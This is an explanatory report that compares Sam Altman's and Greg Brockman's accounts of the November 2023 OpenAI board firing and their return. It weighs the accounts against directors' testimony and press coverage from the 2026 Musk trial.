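# Sam Altman's and Greg Brockman's public accounts of the November 2023 OpenAI firing

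## What happened in November 2023, and where have Altman and Brockman spoken about it?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, and removed Greg Brockman, the president and another co-founder, as chairman of the board. The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no details. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days both men were set to return under a different board. Altman and Brockman have since given their accounts many times, on social media, on podcasts, in essays and, in May 2026, on the witness stand.

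### The board and its reason

Four people could fire Altman as head of OpenAI because of how its founders had structured it. They set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 they restructured it so that it could raise capital from investors, but they left the nonprofit in control. In its announcement of the firing, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities".

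As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shareholders who could vote its directors out. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no say in who sat on the board. Oreskovic (2023) noted in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* that Microsoft also appeared to have had no real warning of the firing. The independent directors held no equity, and their stated duty was to the mission and the principles in OpenAI's Charter, with no mention of investment returns. Nobody inside the structure could overrule them, though investors and employees could leave or threaten to.

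The old board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The outsiders were one vote short of a majority until Sutskever sided with them, which is partly why his change of mind a few days later mattered so much.

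The four gave their reason in one sentence of the announcement. They wrote that, after a "deliberative review process", they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. They no longer had confidence in him. Much of what Altman has since said about the firing responds to this official charge, directly or indirectly. The announcement contains no dates, no subject on which he had misled anyone, and no description of the review. A good part of it concerns the qualifications of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board made interim chief executive.

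The announcement described Brockman's change more blandly, saying he would be "stepping down as chairman" but would keep his job and report to the new chief executive. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had stripped him of the title. He also lost his board seat, since the announcement lists only the other four directors as remaining.

On Sunday night, all four directors signed a memo to staff standing by their decision. They said Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" towards them had undermined their ability to supervise the company. The New York Times saw the memo, and a commenter quoted the newspaper's report in the forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (Larks, 2023). The quoted lines also give no example. By then Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had assured employees that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance" and had attributed it to a breakdown in communication.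 For those first days, the public had a serious charge against Altman but no details.

### The five days

The main events that followed are undisputed. On Friday, hours after the announcement, Brockman resigned in a note to employees that he also posted on X ("Based on today's news, I quit"). By Sunday he and Altman were at OpenAI's headquarters discussing a return, with Murati's support. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to resign and follow them. Those figures come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Altman had his job back five days after the firing.

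The new board at first had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, though Altman regained his seat in March 2024. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to look into the firing, and OpenAI published a summary of the WilmerHale review in March 2024.

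### Where the two men have spoken

These are their main public statements about the episode.

| Date | Speaker | Venue | Form | Under oath? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | Brockman | X | The "timeline post": who told whom what, and when | No |
| 29 November 2023 | Altman | OpenAI's website | Message to staff on his return | No |
| Late November 2023 | Altman | The Verge, a technology news site | Interview | No |
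| December 2023 | Altman | Podcast of the comedian Trevor Noah | Interview | No |
| March 2024 | Altman | Podcast of Lex Fridman, a computer scientist | Long interview | No |
| January 2025 | Altman | His own blog | "Reflections", his main written account | No |
| January 2025 | Altman | Bloomberg Businessweek | Interview | No |
| April 2026 | Altman | His own blog | Personal post | No |
| Spring 2026 | Brockman | The Knowledge Project, a podcast on business and decision-making | Interview | No |
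| Spring 2026 | Both | Core Memory, a technology podcast | Joint interview | No |
| May 2026 | Brockman | Federal court, Oakland | Testimony in the Musk trial | Yes |
| May 2026 | Altman | Federal court, Oakland | Testimony in the Musk trial | Yes |

Brockman's timeline post is the closest thing to a record from the time. He wrote it within hours, while he remembered the calls and messages clearly and before anyone had settled on a version of events. It is probably the best evidence either man has given of when things happened, but it is much weaker evidence of why. Brockman had no part in the four directors' deliberations, so he could report only what they had told him and Altman. He had also just lost his position as chair and quit his job, and he was writing for the public and OpenAI's employees, whose support he and Altman would soon need. The old board's announcement gave no chronology,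 so people had to rely on his.

Altman's statements from late 2023 have a different weakness, which is that he had good reasons to be gracious and say little. He had just been restored as head of a company that needed to calm its staff and customers, and WilmerHale had not yet begun the promised review of the firing. By the time of the Fridman interview, the review was over and he could speak more freely.

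Podcast interviews are good evidence of how Altman and Brockman understand that week, or would like others to understand it, because two hours of talk are harder to script than a page of prose and people volunteer things. They are rather poor evidence of what Altman did or did not tell the directors in 2023. A podcast host seldom has documents to put to a guest, and nobody in the studio argues the other side. If Altman says he told the old board something, the host cannot check it against an email, and Altman can drop the subject whenever he likes.

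The blog posts have no interviewer. Altman published "Reflections" nearly fourteen months after the firing and could choose every word. His concessions there deserve more weight than his assertions because nobody forced him to concede anything, though a modest admission can also be a way to end discussion of a subject.

Brockman has no entry between the timeline post and the spring of 2026, a gap of more than two years in which Altman has six. Brockman worked alongside Altman throughout that gap, so he had ample opportunity to hear and read Altman's versions before discussing the subject at length again. In the Core Memory interview, they answered together. Their agreement is therefore weaker corroboration than agreement between two witnesses who had not spoken to each other.

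### The Musk trial

The only sworn entries in the table come from a lawsuit that was not about the firing. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, then fell out with the others and stopped funding it. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. He accused them of betraying a shared plan to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to the Associated Press account in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from the board. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit permanently, that Musk had known this, and that he was suing because he could not control the company. By then Musk also had a competing AI firm, xAI.

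None of those claims depends on why the old board dismissed Altman, but the firing came up at trial because it bore on his character. Musk said the deceptive conduct he was complaining of was the same conduct the directors had noticed in 2023. There was little documentary evidence to settle the case, so much depended on whether jurors found the witnesses honest. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that neither side had produced conclusive evidence, and quoted the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, as saying that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

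Jurors in a case about charitable trusts heard Toner and McCauley explain their votes. They also heard Sutskever confirm that he had written a memo for the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. When Altman testified on 12 May, Musk's lawyers confronted him with testimony from Sutskever, Toner and Murati. They also raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he has a financial stake, including the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

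Musk lost on 18 May 2026, when the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that he had sued too late. The limit was three years, so a suit filed in 2024 could reach back only to 2021. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company had existed since 2019. The judge, Gonzalez Rogers, had twice declined to decide the point before trial because it was a dispute of fact, as the Daily Journal explained. The jury also found for Microsoft on the same ground. Its verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

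Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk was right that the jurors never ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had wronged him. Nor did they rule on whether Altman had misled the old board, so OpenAI's win doesn't show whether the firing was justified.

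The testimony is still better evidence than the interviews, mainly because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and the lawyer asking the questions has the emails and has heard the other witnesses. These safeguards work best on narrow matters of fact, such as whether someone wrote a given message, and much less well on motives or a man's opinion of his own character, because there is little to check those answers against.

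Both men also had a great deal to lose. Altman could have lost his board seat, and Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. The company was then valued at $852 billion and was moving towards a stock market listing. They were also less free to speak in court than on a podcast. When Altman remarked that Musk had tried to kill OpenAI's charity, "I guess twice", Musk's lawyer objected and the judge struck the remark from the record.

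Press reports of testimony also need some care, because journalists in a courtroom write down quotations quickly. In the Associated Press story that OPB carried, Altman calls his break with Musk "an extremely painful thing for me". Ortutay and O'Brien's story, also for the Associated Press, has "incredibly painful" in what appears to be the same sentence. The difference doesn't matter here, but an argument about candour can easily depend on a single word, and that requires the court transcript.

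## How do Altman and Brockman describe the firing and the return?

Brockman's timeline post was the first account from either man, and Axios published the full text in *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president*. Brockman wrote it for both of them ("Sam and I are shocked and saddened by what the board did today") and Altman reposted it, so it is fair to treat it as a joint statement.

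### The timeline post

According to the post, Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday night to ask whether they could talk at noon on Friday. Altman joined a Google Meet call and found every director there except Brockman, the chairman. Sutskever told him that the board was firing him and that the news would go out very soon. At 12:19 Sutskever texted Brockman to ask for a quick call, and at 12:23 he sent a link. On that call Brockman learned that Altman had been fired and that he himself had lost his board seat, but that he was "vital to the company" and would keep his job. OpenAI published its announcement at around the same time. As far as the two men knew, Murati had found out the night before, and the rest of the management team found out shortly after the announcement.

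Brockman was on only one of the two calls, so his account of the noon call must have come from Altman. The most reliable part of his post is the times he gave to the minute, which come from messages on his own phone. He later testified that his call lasted eight minutes. If it began when the link arrived, the directors had finished both calls by a little after 12:30. A person familiar with the situation told Axios that Microsoft heard one minute before the public did.

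Brockman gave no reason for the firing in his post. The official charge that Altman "was not consistently candid" was public by that evening, but Brockman neither repeated nor answered it. He wrote only that he and Altman were "still trying to figure out exactly what happened". Altman gave more detail about the noon call when he testified in May 2026. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, he said the directors told him he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain why. He said he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos: "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it." They replied that it was too late to stop. So Altman had heard the charge and argued about the method before Brockman wrote the post, which readers that night could not have known. The post could still be true, since a charge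 without particulars would leave anyone guessing.

The account from that night also omits earlier conflict on the board. According to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, Brockman testified in 2026 that he had supported removing Toner and at least partly recusing D'Angelo, both of whom voted to dismiss Altman. The account doesn't mention the Sutskever memo either, though Brockman may not have known of it then.

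### What Brockman has added since

Brockman's resignation message to staff, which Data Center Dynamics printed alongside the timeline, is warm and short. He wrote that he was proud of what they had built since starting in his apartment eight years earlier, wished them well, and said he still believed in the mission of creating safe AGI. He gave "today's news" as his reason for leaving and made no complaint about the directors. Three researchers also quit: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating AI's potential risks; and Szymon Sidor, who had been there seven years. This was already the start of a team, and the last line of the timeline post ("Greater things coming soon") suggests that Brockman was thinking of forming one.

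Brockman went into detail only on 22 April 2026, in an interview that The Knowledge Project's *OpenAI Co-Founder* (2026) billed as his most detailed first-person account of the 72 hours after the firing. The podcast's own page, Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, lists the main new items, including "Phoenix", a backup company that he and others designed at Altman's house the morning after the firing, and Sutskever's change of side, in a tweet that "changed everything". A machine-generated summary of the episode, Summify's *OpenAI Co-Founder on the AI Race, the Sam Altman Firing*, adds that Brockman talked briefly with his wife before resigning, that the scale of the staff's support surprised him, and that so many people signed the petition at once that the document crashed. Software can garble an interview, so these details are less certain than the outline.

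On Monday 20 November, Sutskever tweeted that he regretted his part in the board's actions. The three outside directors could still outvote him, but he was the only one of the four directors who worked at OpenAI, and he had told both Altman and Brockman the news himself. After his tweet, no director who worked at the company was defending the decision. Altman's accounts give the tweet much less weight. He described the whole weekend to Fridman without mentioning it, and in "Reflections" he credited two friends from outside the company with saving OpenAI.

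Brockman testified about two weeks after the podcast. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), he said the directors gave him no reason for removing him and their actions felt wrong to him: "Wrongly conceived, wrongly executed." He expected to start a new AI company with Altman and began planning it with the others who had quit. Nadella called to ask whether something terrible had happened. Brockman told him no, and a start-up inside Microsoft then became another option.

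All of this fits the timeline post. The only new part is his judgment of the directors, which he had kept out of both messages in 2023. His answer to Nadella is weaker evidence than it may sound, because he testified that the directors had explained nothing to him.

### Altman's weekend

Altman gives his fullest account in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024. He had already told Trevor Noah how the firing began, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sam Altman tells Trevor Noah what he really thinks about his ouster*. He was in Las Vegas for the Formula One Grand Prix and took the call in his hotel room, not knowing what it was about. Afterwards messages came in so fast that iMessage stopped working on his phone.

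Altman told Fridman that he couldn't get many answers that Friday, but reasoned that "the board gets to do this". After "a little period of confusion and rage" he accepted the decision. He had always liked working with the researchers most, and he thought he could now run "a very focused AGI research effort". By Friday night he was talking to people about what came next. OpenAI's executives told him that evening that they would fight the firing. He said he went to bed still excited about the new effort, and that it had not occurred to him that anyone might undo the board's decision.

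On Saturday morning two of the directors called Altman. They said they had not meant to destabilise things and asked whether he would talk about coming back. At first he didn't want to. Then he thought about OpenAI's staff, partners and shareholders, and told the directors what he would need. For the rest of the weekend he and his colleagues kept hearing that a deal was nearly done, while other companies tried to recruit the staff. Every few hours he expected the talks to end. On Sunday evening the board appointed Shear instead, which Altman called "the low point of the whole thing".

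Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive and a friend of both Altman and Shear, gives a similar account of Sunday. According to Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says Airbnb’s CEO and a ‘legendary’ VC saved OpenAI*, Chesky told CNBC in June 2024 that the hardest moment came when Shear took over after the board had led Altman to believe he would be reinstated. Chesky was firmly on Altman's side, so his account supports Altman's but doesn't independently confirm it. It also doesn't establish who raised Altman's hopes. Two directors who sounded him out may have seemed more encouraging than all four together were prepared to be.

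Altman's account in *Reflections* (2025) is shorter and does not go day by day. He wrote that being fired felt "like a dream gone wrong", and that the strangest part was the "fog of war", in which none of them could get a satisfactory answer about what had happened, or why. A text exchange from the time, which became a popular joke during the trial, supports at least his description of the confusion. Altman asked Murati whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

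In a footnote to the essay, Altman thanked Chesky and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who worked "around the clock for days". He was "reasonably confident" that OpenAI would have fallen apart without them, and said they stopped him from making several mistakes, which he did not name. One mistake was probably launching the new company, since Rogelberg writes that both men helped talk him out of it. Rogelberg also writes that Chesky told him to be willing to fight back "at least a little more".

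Altman's misery continued after his return. He told Fridman that he barely slept or ate for four and a half days and ran on adrenaline, then spent a month, maybe 45 days, in a "fugue state", drifting through the days and wanting to crawl into a cave while he had to keep running the company. He gave the Noah interview during that period. In it he said the experience had been very painful, but he also called the greater empathy he had gained "a blessing in disguise" and said he was happy to have had the experience. Nobody would guess from the interview that he was as low as he later said, so his public statements from those weeks are a poor guide to his state of mind.

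Altman and Brockman describe the firing as a surprise in every version of their accounts. On the night, both said they were "shocked". At Davos in January 2024, Altman said it had caught him "off guard" (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'*). He told Fridman that the firing had made him less trusting by default, which he disliked. In court, he again said he had been completely shocked.

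### Love, anger and betrayal

Altman's descriptions of his feelings vary much more. He told Fridman that "the dominant emotion of the weekend was love, not hate". In May 2026 he told the jury that he had been "very angry and hurt and upset" and that it "felt like an incredible betrayal" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

The two statements are compatible because they are mostly about different people. The love Altman described to Fridman came largely from colleagues and from people he had not spoken to in a decade, who filled his phone with kind messages. On the Friday evening, he posted that the experience was like "reading your own eulogy while you're still alive". The betrayal came from the directors.

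In the same interview, Altman said that, apart from one moment on Sunday night, he would not characterise his emotions as anger or hate. This conflicts with his other statements. A few minutes earlier he had told Fridman about his rage on Friday. In November 2023 he had told The Verge that his reaction to the directors' call on Saturday was "I'm hurt and angry, and I think this sucks", and that it took him a few minutes to get over "the ego and emotions", as PC Gamer quoted him. He told Noah that early that same morning he couldn't sleep and wrote himself a note about how to help people who might one day blame him "like I'm blaming the board right now". He testified that he was "still very angry" when he discussed returning.

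This is a real contradiction, but it concerns how Altman felt rather than what anyone did. His statements from before and after the Fridman interview agree with each other and conflict with his claim that he was angry only on Sunday. He was most likely being tactful in the interview. By March 2024 he was running OpenAI again, D'Angelo was still a director, and Altman was telling Fridman that he hoped to work with Sutskever for the rest of his career.

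Altman's tone also differed between two pieces that came out on the same Sunday in January 2025, his essay "Reflections" and his interview with Bloomberg Businessweek. In the essay, he called the affair "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". In the interview, according to Quartz, he said that Shear's appointment had made him angrier than anything else in the whole period, "because that was real deception". These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since well-meaning people can deceive. Because the pieces appeared together, a change of heart is unlikely to explain the difference in tone. He seems to have been more forgiving in writing than in conversation.

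The testimony is harsher again in one respect. Altman said he had expected to have to "clean up a mess I didn't make", which seems at odds with "myself included". But Lopatto and Field's report presents this as his thinking in 2023, and he may well have judged his own part differently a year later. He also told the jury that he felt badly about "the misunderstandings" with the board. Overall, this looks like a change of emphasis.

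### Accepting the firing while planning a rival

Altman's quick acceptance on Friday is consistent with his plans for a competing company, because he accepted that he had lost the job but still meant to build AGI somewhere else. Chesky had to urge him to fight back, which suggests that the acceptance was genuine.

The accounts differ on the size of the plan. Altman described it to Fridman as a focused research effort. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that his first thought was to start another AI company, and Rogelberg adds that he planned to pitch ideas to investors with Brockman. Brockman said the venture had a name and a planning session, and that several people had quit to join it. These may all describe one plan, but Altman gave Fridman the mildest version. The difference matters because a rival that could hire away OpenAI's researchers put pressure on the directors, whether or not Altman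 and Brockman intended it to.

The accounts also differ on the order of events. The Fridman interview places the new venture on Friday night and the start of talks about returning on Saturday, while Farnam Street's page says Phoenix was designed on Saturday morning, when the directors also called. If that is right, the two men were preparing a competitor at about the time the board's side opened talks. Summify's summary also says the group negotiated with the board while sketching the new company. This was not improper, and most people in their position would want a fallback, but it means Altman had an alternative when he named his terms.

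The accounts also differ on a smaller point, which is whose house they used. Brockman said on the podcast that the planning happened at Altman's house, while Altman testified that he went to Brockman's, wanting to find a way to stabilise OpenAI. They had a whole weekend and could easily have used both houses. It is harder to tell whether Altman's stated purpose fits what he told Fridman, because Lopatto and Field don't say when the visit took place. If Altman went after the Saturday call, the accounts are consistent. If he went on Friday night, he was trying to rescue OpenAI at a point when, as he told Fridman, he had moved on. The full trial transcript might settle the timing.

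### Invited back, on conditions

Altman has said since November 2023, with little variation, that the board asked him to return. He told The Verge that "some of the board" called him, told Noah that "a couple of the board members" did, and told Fridman that two did. In court he went slightly further, saying he had gone back at the board's invitation. In his earlier accounts, the callers asked whether he would like to talk about coming back, and two directors out of four could not have offered him the job by themselves.

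Altman told Fridman that he needed new board members to return because he didn't think he could work with the old board "in the same configuration", although he was grateful that D'Angelo stayed. The parties settled on a board of three and had to find two people quickly. The old directors suggested Summers. Altman thought he had suggested Taylor before that weekend, but Taylor had been too busy then. He said they had no time for a rigorous process because they were making these decisions "on the battlefield".

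At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used Altman's conditions for returning to argue that the nonprofit board did not truly control who ran OpenAI. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reported that Molo produced texts from the weekend after the firing in which Altman, Nadella and Taylor discussed appointments, including Taylor's, to a new board that would suit all three of them. Altman answered that he had needed such reassurances before he could come back, and that the same directors who fired him had appointed the new members and rehired him. OpenAI's lawyer later went over this point with him again.

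Altman told the jury that he almost didn't return, "because I was so upset". He said he could have made a lot of money and had an easier life at Microsoft, but he cared about the mission and the people and was willing to "run back into a burning building". Piedmont Exedra reported that his key condition was for the old board to leave and be replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me".

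"Invited back" and "on my terms" are compatible. The talks began with an invitation, and the conditions largely explain why they ended with three of the four directors who had voted against Altman gone. Altman is formally correct that the old board made the appointments, but it did so while almost the entire staff was threatening to leave. In a 2024 podcast clip that Molo played to the jury, Altman conceded that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work".

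Altman had publicly explained the condition to Fridman two years earlier, so Molo did not catch him hiding it. Altman told Fridman that the search was for people whom both OpenAI's executives and the old directors would find reasonable. The texts showed that this explanation left out Nadella, who was discussing the names with Altman that weekend even though Microsoft had no formal say in the matter.

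## Why do they say Altman was fired, and how does he answer the charge of dishonesty?

Altman's explanation of the firing has changed much more than his account of the week itself. At first he said only that nobody had given him a real answer. Over the next two and a half years he admitted more about his own part, but nearly all of it concerned how he had handled quarrels with other directors. He has never admitted to misleading the board. Brockman has said much less about why Altman was fired, but his testimony supplied one important part of the explanation.

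### How Altman's explanation changed

Altman said little about why he was fired until 8 March 2024, the day OpenAI published its summary of the WilmerHale review. He wrote on X that he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled the situation "with more grace and care". He apologised and said he assumed everyone involved had "a genuine belief in the crucial importance of getting AGI right", according to Maginative's *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman, Adds Three New Directors After Review*. He didn't name the director. It was probably Toner, since Brockman later testified that he had supported removing Toner in 2023.

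Later that month Altman told Fridman that the directors were on the whole well-meaning people who had made bad decisions under stress and time pressure. His earlier post on X had instead pointed to something he had done himself, which he discussed again in January 2025.

"Reflections" includes the phrase "myself included" but gives no example of what Altman did wrong. He gave one in a Bloomberg Businessweek interview published the same day. He said he'd had issues with "various board members" over what he saw as conflicts of interest "or otherwise problematic behavior", and that they disliked "the way that I tried to get them off the board". Futurism also quoted his next words, "Lesson learned on that."

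This is the most informative thing Altman has said about the cause, and it can count for or against him. Directors who expected to lose their seats had a selfish reason to fire him first. But if Altman was dishonest in trying to remove them, that was part of the conduct they complained of. In *OpenAI #10*, the newsletter writer thezvi thought it likely that Altman had lied to directors about one another to build a majority, but this is an inference, and thezvi cites no document for it. Altman says he regrets "the way" he did it, which concedes a problem with his method, but he has not explained what the problem was.

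In the same interview he complained of "another old board member leaking fake news to the press", but did not specify which reports were false. He did regret demanding during the negotiations that the whole board quit before he would come back, though he said the demand had felt just at the time.

Altman made his bluntest admission in April 2026. Early that month, the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into whether people could trust him. Days later, after an attack on his home, Altman wrote a blog post in which he called the article "incendiary". TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* quoted him as writing that he was awake in the middle of the night and "pissed". TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reported that in the same post he wrote that he was not proud of being conflict-averse, or of "handling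 myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", which he blamed for a "huge mess".

Calling Altman "conflict-averse" is odd, given that he tried to get colleagues off a board, but it makes more sense if he avoided arguing openly and worked through other people. His critics describe similar behavior much more harshly. In a passage that thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI #16*, an unnamed board member told Farrow and Marantz that Altman combined "a strong desire to please people" with "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving them.

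About a month after the blog post, Altman testified in the Musk trial and conceded less. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said. California Insider gives his fuller answer, in which he said he felt badly "for the misunderstandings" but had never intended them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he refused to concede that the directors had fired him for lying, and insisted that it was all miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. In April he had admitted behaving badly, but his May testimony described misunderstandings, which involve both sides. The two accounts are compatible, but he was testifying as a defendant against a plaintiff who wanted him off OpenAI's board, so he had good reason to choose the milder word.

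### Brockman and the fight over board seats

Brockman has not offered a theory of why Altman was fired. His most useful evidence is his sworn statement that he had supported removing Toner and recusing D'Angelo from at least some board business. This supports what Altman told Bloomberg and shows that Altman was not alone in wanting changes.

Each seat mattered because the board was so small. If Toner had left and not been replaced, the insiders would have had a three-to-two majority, though D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever together could still have outvoted Altman and Brockman.

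When Brockman wrote the timeline post, he already knew of a dispute with two of the four directors who had just voted. He may not have connected it with the vote, but readers would have supposed that there had been no earlier conflict with the board. Altman first hinted at one in March 2024, and Brockman's own part in the dispute became public only at the trial.

The complaints also involved Brockman more than the post suggests. According to thezvi, the New Yorker confirmed that Sutskever had gathered material to show that neither Altman nor Brockman should be running OpenAI. Farrow and Marantz also described an old private pact, under which Altman would become chief executive and resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary. All three men confirmed the pact existed. Altman disputed the magazine's description and said he took the job only because the others asked him to. Brockman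 called the promise informal and "purely altruistic". Altman may well have meant it that way, but directors were alarmed when they later learned of it, because their chief executive had in effect chosen his own overseers without telling them.

Brockman himself once had doubts about Altman. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, produced a message from 2017 in which Brockman and Sutskever told Altman they did not trust his judgments during negotiations over OpenAI's structure. They asked him whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". The message predates the firing by six years and is mostly about judgment and motive, so it is weak evidence on whether Altman was honest with the board in 2023.

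### The case against Altman

Toner testified by video that the decision had "no one single cause". The directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Toner said a starting point was when Sutskever confided some of his own concerns, Ortutay and O'Brien reported.

McCauley, also on video, described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior managers had raised. She testified that the directors seriously doubted whether they could believe what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The directors also heard that others at OpenAI had begun "copying" the dishonesty.

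In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of pitting his executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying" that was reducing trust and productivity at the company. Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Sutskever testified he had been concerned for about a year and had spent months gathering evidence. The evidence included about seventy pages of Slack messages, which he sent to the directors as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman.

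Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's return within days of voting to dismiss him, which is the obvious objection to all this. But he testified that he signed it to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, a reason that would apply whether or not the memo was accurate. He also estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he had little to gain by damaging its chief executive in front of a jury.

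Murati, who had supported Altman's return in 2023, testified that he had sown "chaos" and distrust among executives, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Her testimony fits the memo's complaint about executives.

The charge is weakened by the fact that most of the individual incidents are small. Farrow and Marantz examined Sutskever's material along with notes by Dario Amodei, an OpenAI executive who left in 2020 and co-founded its rival Anthropic. In both, they found alleged deceptions but no "smoking gun". The long list included offering two people the same job and telling contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream, and they wrote that a reader might shrug at any one of them.

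Amodei gave a sharper example in his notes. He wrote that Altman denied that the Microsoft deal contained a certain clause, and that Amodei had to read it aloud from the text. Altman told the magazine that he didn't remember this. Amodei now competes with him, and the exchange took place years before the firing, but other people in the room could confirm or deny the claim.

### Did the directors tell him why?

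In public, Altman has mostly talked about whether the directors told him their reasons for firing him. Whether he had misled them, and whether that justified firing him, are separate questions.

Altman testified that the board offered little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming, Quartz (2026) reported. This account has good support. Nadella, whose company Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, testified that he talked to directors but could not get clear answers about the specifics, and came away thinking there might have been some "jealousies". It was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Nadella was not neutral, since Microsoft was a co-defendant and had wanted Altman's team kept together. But his testimony fits the directors' public statements,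 which gave no examples either. thezvi, who is much more sympathetic to the directors, called their failure to tell their side a fatal mistake and attributed it partly to legal fears.

But Altman did know the general charge. Farrow and Marantz reported a tense call after the firing in which the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call said that he repeatedly complained, in cruder words, that the situation was messed up, and that he told the directors, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine that he did not recall saying this, but he did not deny it.

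An exhausted man might make this remark to mean that he would always be hard to manage, so it isn't a confession to lying. The call itself is better evidence, because it shows that the directors had told Altman what kind of conduct they objected to while his return was still in question. He also knew that he had been trying to remove some of them. His statement in "Reflections" that he and others could not get "satisfactory answers" is accurate only in the sense that the answer he had contained no particulars he could check or rebut.

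By 2026 that complaint was much weaker, because four former colleagues had given their reasons under oath and the New Yorker had described the memo.

### Did he mislead them?

Altman has answered only one specific accusation in any detail, that the board was not told in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in 2024 that the board learned of it from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, but she and Toner agree on the main point.

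Altman told Bloomberg that he had "a different memory and interpretation" of the launch, but accepted that he had not told the directors it was going to be "a huge deal". If he mentioned it in passing as a minor release, the directors might easily have forgotten it, and both sides could be describing the same events. Toner's version, however, rules out even a passing mention. A board paper or an email from that month would be much better evidence than anyone's memory.

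Zilis had other doubts about Altman's candour, including one about a proposal that OpenAI sign a large energy supply agreement, as described in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. On his conflicts of interest in general, Altman said he had disclosed them fully and stepped back from decisions where appropriate.

Altman also told Bloomberg, more generally, that he didn't think he had been "sneaky". He conceded only that, because he was moving so fast, "the board did not understand the full picture". He invited the interviewer to ask any current director whether he had ever done anything sneaky. Their answers would not have settled much, because D'Angelo was the only current director besides Altman who had served on the old board.

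When Altman said that the board lacked the full picture, he came close to accepting the directors' public charge that he was "not consistently candid", since a chief executive can fail to be candid through haste, without any wish to deceive. He still rejected the stronger charge, made in the memo and in McCauley's testimony, that he lied. His sworn statement that he was not "trying" to deceive the board likewise denies only intent, and leaves open whether the directors ended up with false beliefs because of what he told them or left out.

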